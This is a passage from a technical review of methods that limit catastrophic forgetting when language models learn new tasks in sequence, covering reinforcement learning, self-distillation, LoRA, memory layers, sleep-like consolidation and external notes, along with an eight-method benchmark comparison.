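With GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, the model lost 10.9 points on average, about half as much as with supervised training. It then scored 15.3% on navigation, lower than the 20.8% it had scored before any training. These losses are far too large to call reinforcement learning resistant to forgetting.

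Luo and colleagues argue that KL divergence on the new task is the wrong quantity to control, because a model can behave much as before on new prompts and very differently on old ones. They prove a limit on forgetting that uses the old prompts instead:

loss on an old task ≤ B √(H·D / 2).

B is the range of possible scores, H is the maximum length of an answer in tokens, and D is the average KL divergence per token on old prompts. If scores run from 0 to 1, answers have up to 200 tokens and D is 0.0001, the score can't fall by more than 0.1, or ten points out of 100. For answers ten times as long, the limit rises to about 32 points, which is too loose to guarantee much for long reasoning.

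Since old prompts are often unavailable, their method, Continual Policy Optimization (CPO), uses the weights as a substitute. After each task, it marks the weights that changed most and discourages further changes to them. For n marked weights, it adds to the loss

(λ/n) Σ |θᵢ − θ*ᵢ|,

where θ*ᵢ is the value of a weight at the end of the previous task. This resembles EWC, but it needs no Fisher information and penalises the size of a change instead of its square. A squared penalty hardly resists very small changes, which can add up over many weights. When Luo and colleagues gave CPO a squared penalty, its final score fell from 67.3% to 57.4%, little better than GSPO with no protection. So EWC's poor results on language models may owe something to the shape of its penalty as well as to its choice of weights.

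CPO barely reduced new learning here, but its average score on other abilities obscures a loss. Accuracy on RealworldQA, a test about everyday photographs, fell from 68.2% to 49.4%, while several maths and chart scores rose.

The amount of forgetting also depends on the tasks. *Combating Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Domain Adaptation via Knowledge Recasting* (Liu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to teach two text models household tasks in a simulated home, then online shopping, then web search. Both models lost only 1.5 points on the earlier tasks. These are text tasks and the MRCL tasks involve images, but we can't tell from the two studies whether images, unfamiliar content or something else caused the difference in forgetting.

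### A model that teaches itself

Reinforcement learning needs a way to score answers, and many developers have only examples. Self-distillation makes on-policy training possible with examples alone. It works because a language model can often do a task better with a worked example in its prompt. *iSDFT* (2026) describes the procedure, known as SDFT:

1. The model sees only the question and writes an answer. In this role it is the "student".
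2. The same model also sees a worked example. In this role it is the "teacher", and it gives its own probabilities for each next token of the student's answer.
3. Training reduces the KL divergence between the student's probabilities and the teacher's.

After training, the model should behave as if the example were still in its prompt. The student learns from text it wrote itself, and the teacher's probabilities come from the same model, so the target should be closer to the model's usual behaviour than an answer written by a person or another model would be.

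The results depend heavily on the extra information the teacher receives. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026) used the method to teach a model facts from articles. The trained model answered 89% of questions correctly when the teacher had seen both the article and a worked answer, and 75% when it had seen only the article. The method therefore depends on how well the model can use material in its prompt, because a teacher that still fails when given an example can't provide useful training.

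SDFT also doesn't limit how far the model moves from its old behaviour. *iSDFT* points out that ordinary SDFT treats the teacher as the complete solution, which favours learning the new material over staying close to that behaviour.

Liu and colleagues use a different method to bring new material closer to what the model has already learned. They add a general description of the solution to each training problem, such as "isolate the variable, solve, and verify the result". The model can then connect an unfamiliar problem with a procedure it has already learned. They compared this method with ordinary supervised training on four areas of maths, taught in sequence. A Qwen model with 3 billion weights averaged 26.3% on the four areas before training, 20.0% after ordinary training and 25.1% after training with the descriptions. Its score on the GSM8K maths problems fell from 63.0% to 7.6% after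 ordinary training and to 39.2% with the descriptions. The method prevented much of the loss, but the model still ended slightly worse than it began on the subjects it was learning. A Llama model of the same size did improve, from 8.7% to 22.8%.

### Changing fewer weights

LoRA, which several earlier experiments used, limits the form of the changes. For a matrix of original weights W₀ with d rows and k columns, it trains two thin matrices and adds their product:

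W = W₀ + BA.

B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns, where r is small. If d and k are 4,096 and r is 16, LoRA trains 131,072 numbers instead of 16.8 million, which is 0.8% as many.

Training fewer numbers doesn't guarantee less forgetting, because the product BA can still be large. Even with r = 1, BA can push the model's internal states in one shared direction, which is enough to cause serious forgetting. When Palit and colleagues removed a single direction from each weight change in OLMo, most of the lost facts returned. This may help explain why LoRA reduced forgetting in some of the earlier experiments and increased it in others.

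LoRA may work better when combined with other protections. In *Simple Recipe Works*, Hu, Shim and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned pre-trained robot models on a sequence of simulated tasks, using LoRA and GRPO with no other protection. Across three sets of tasks, the average change in success on earlier tasks ranged from a loss of 1.0 point to a gain of 2.4 points. Final success rates were 81%, 93% and 90%, compared with 86%, 96% and 91% for joint training. Success on tasks not used in training also rose by 3 to 6 points.

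Adding EWC to the same set-up made the result worse. On the first set, it lowered the final success rate from 81% to 66%. Forgetting was under one point with or without EWC, so the penalty mainly hindered learning.

Hu and colleagues found that forgetting increased significantly if they removed any one of pre-training, LoRA or on-policy learning, so on-policy learning was not enough by itself. The models also began with success rates of 56–83% on the three sets. This gave them rewards to learn from, which a robot that never succeeds would not get.

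A more selective approach gives the model a memory layer with many separate slots, and each input uses only a few of them. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) describes sparse memory finetuning, which trains only such slots. In terms of the toy model at the start, this reduces the overlap between old and new inputs. It should work best for separate facts, since unrelated facts can use different slots. It protects less against forgetting if training on the new material changes a slot that many old texts also use. Most existing models also have no such layer.

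### Parts that learn at different speeds

Another approach lets some parts of a model change quickly and others slowly. The fast parts can pick up new information at once, while the slow parts keep useful information for longer. In *Memory for Large Language Models*, Zhoubian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) list Nested Learning, a 2025 design, among systems of this kind. Its modules can keep updating while people use the model. Zhoubian and colleagues warn that systems which train themselves during use can drift, become unstable or optimise the wrong goal.

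Suppose a slow weight moves 0.1% of the way towards a fast weight at every step. If the fast weight jumps to a new value and stays there, the slow weight moves only about 10% of the way in 100 steps, but more than 99% in 5,000. Slow weights therefore protect old knowledge from a brief change in the data, but if the change lasts, the system also needs a way to decide what to keep.

Google's researchers propose a separate phase for this, which they compare to sleep. *The sleep framework* (Google Research, October 2026) presents it as a way for a model to take in new facts continuously with less forgetting. *Language Models Need Sleep* (2026) tests a process called memory consolidation, which is meant to help a model learn continually and use long texts. In one test, models learn to translate new languages from material in their prompts, either one language or several in succession. The paper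 compares the process with EWC and with models that skip the sleep phase, and varies the number of consolidation stages and how often the most stable memory changes.

Such designs are not yet the normal way to run a language model. In October 2026, Google Research still described deployed models as largely static, containing no information from after a fixed date.

### Knowledge kept outside the weights

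Developers can also leave the weights unchanged and give the model new information when a task requires it. A system can search a collection of documents, keep notes about earlier conversations or store instructions for tasks it has done before. *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a shift towards such systems, which now include libraries of skills that a model writes for itself.

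Storing new information in notes outside the model avoids forgetting in the weights, and a developer can correct an outdated fact by editing a document. But the system has to find the right note, and the model must be able to use it. Long notes also require a lot of computation. Zhoubian and colleagues point out that the computation needed for standard attention grows with the square of the text's length, so a prompt ten times as long needs about a hundred times as much.

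Notes can help a model complete tasks as well as recall facts. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* tested a model with 32 billion weights on chains of actions in an email program, where each step depended on the one before. The model completed 46.5% of three-step chains with a notebook of advice drawn from earlier attempts, and 32.4% without it. Its success rate still fell as the chains grew longer. A model with 8 billion weights completed none of the three-step chains at first, and 40% after supervised training on a stronger model's successful attempts.

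### Eight methods compared

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* also compares eight methods on the same model, Qwen3-8B, and gives them equal computing budgets within each benchmark. GEPA rewrites the model's prompt, and ACE keeps a notebook of advice. Supervised fine-tuning, SDFT, GRPO and SDPO change all the weights. Cartridges trains a small added component for each stage, while In-place TTT adjusts some weights for each input and then resets them.

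In the first test, the model learned three unrelated tasks in turn: using software tools, answering financial questions and answering biology questions. GEPA raised the finance score by almost 40%, but nearly all of the gain disappeared after the biology stage. The weights had not changed, so the forgetting happened in the prompt. If a system keeps rewriting one short set of instructions, new advice can replace old advice, as new training can overwrite old weights. A larger store of separate notes would avoid this, but the system would then have to find the right note.

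SDFT was the only method that finished with all three scores at or above their starting levels. Cartridges and In-place TTT caused less forgetting than the prompt methods but did not steadily improve performance on the new tasks.

In two further tests, the facts changed instead of the task. One used monthly copies of Wikipedia from November 2025 to February 2026 and had questions about facts that had changed and facts that had not, with answers scored from 0 to 1. The other used companies' annual reports from 2015 to 2020, one year at a time, to predict whether their share prices would rise or fall over the next 30 days. The table shows four of the methods.

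| Method | Facts that changed | Facts that stayed the same | Share prices in later years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GEPA | Best score, 0.24 at the end | 0.32 → 0.26 | Accuracy fell |
| SDFT | Struggled to learn them | 0.30 → 0.15 | Rose to about 62% |
| GRPO | 1.6 points above the start on average | No matching loss | Accuracy fell |
| Cartridges | 0.8 points below the start on average | Little change | About 55–58% |

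No method did best on every task. GRPO handled changed facts better than the other methods that train the weights, because the right answers gave it a clear reward. Share prices give a noisy reward, since a sensible prediction often turns out wrong, and GRPO may then reinforce the wrong answers. Compared with GRPO, SDFT did worse on changed facts and better on share prices.

The share-price result calls for some caution. A model that learns to predict "up" more often will do well in any year when most shares rise, even if it has learned nothing from the reports. Fewer later years also remain as training proceeds, so one unusual year can change the average.

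The poor result for SDFT on changed facts may not apply to the original method, which gives the teacher a worked example. The comparison instead used the model from the previous stage as the teacher. That model lacks the new fact, so it trains the student back towards the old answer. A teacher with the updated article in its prompt would favour the new answer. The comparison also covers only one fairly small model without extended reasoning, and the methods might rank differently on a larger one.
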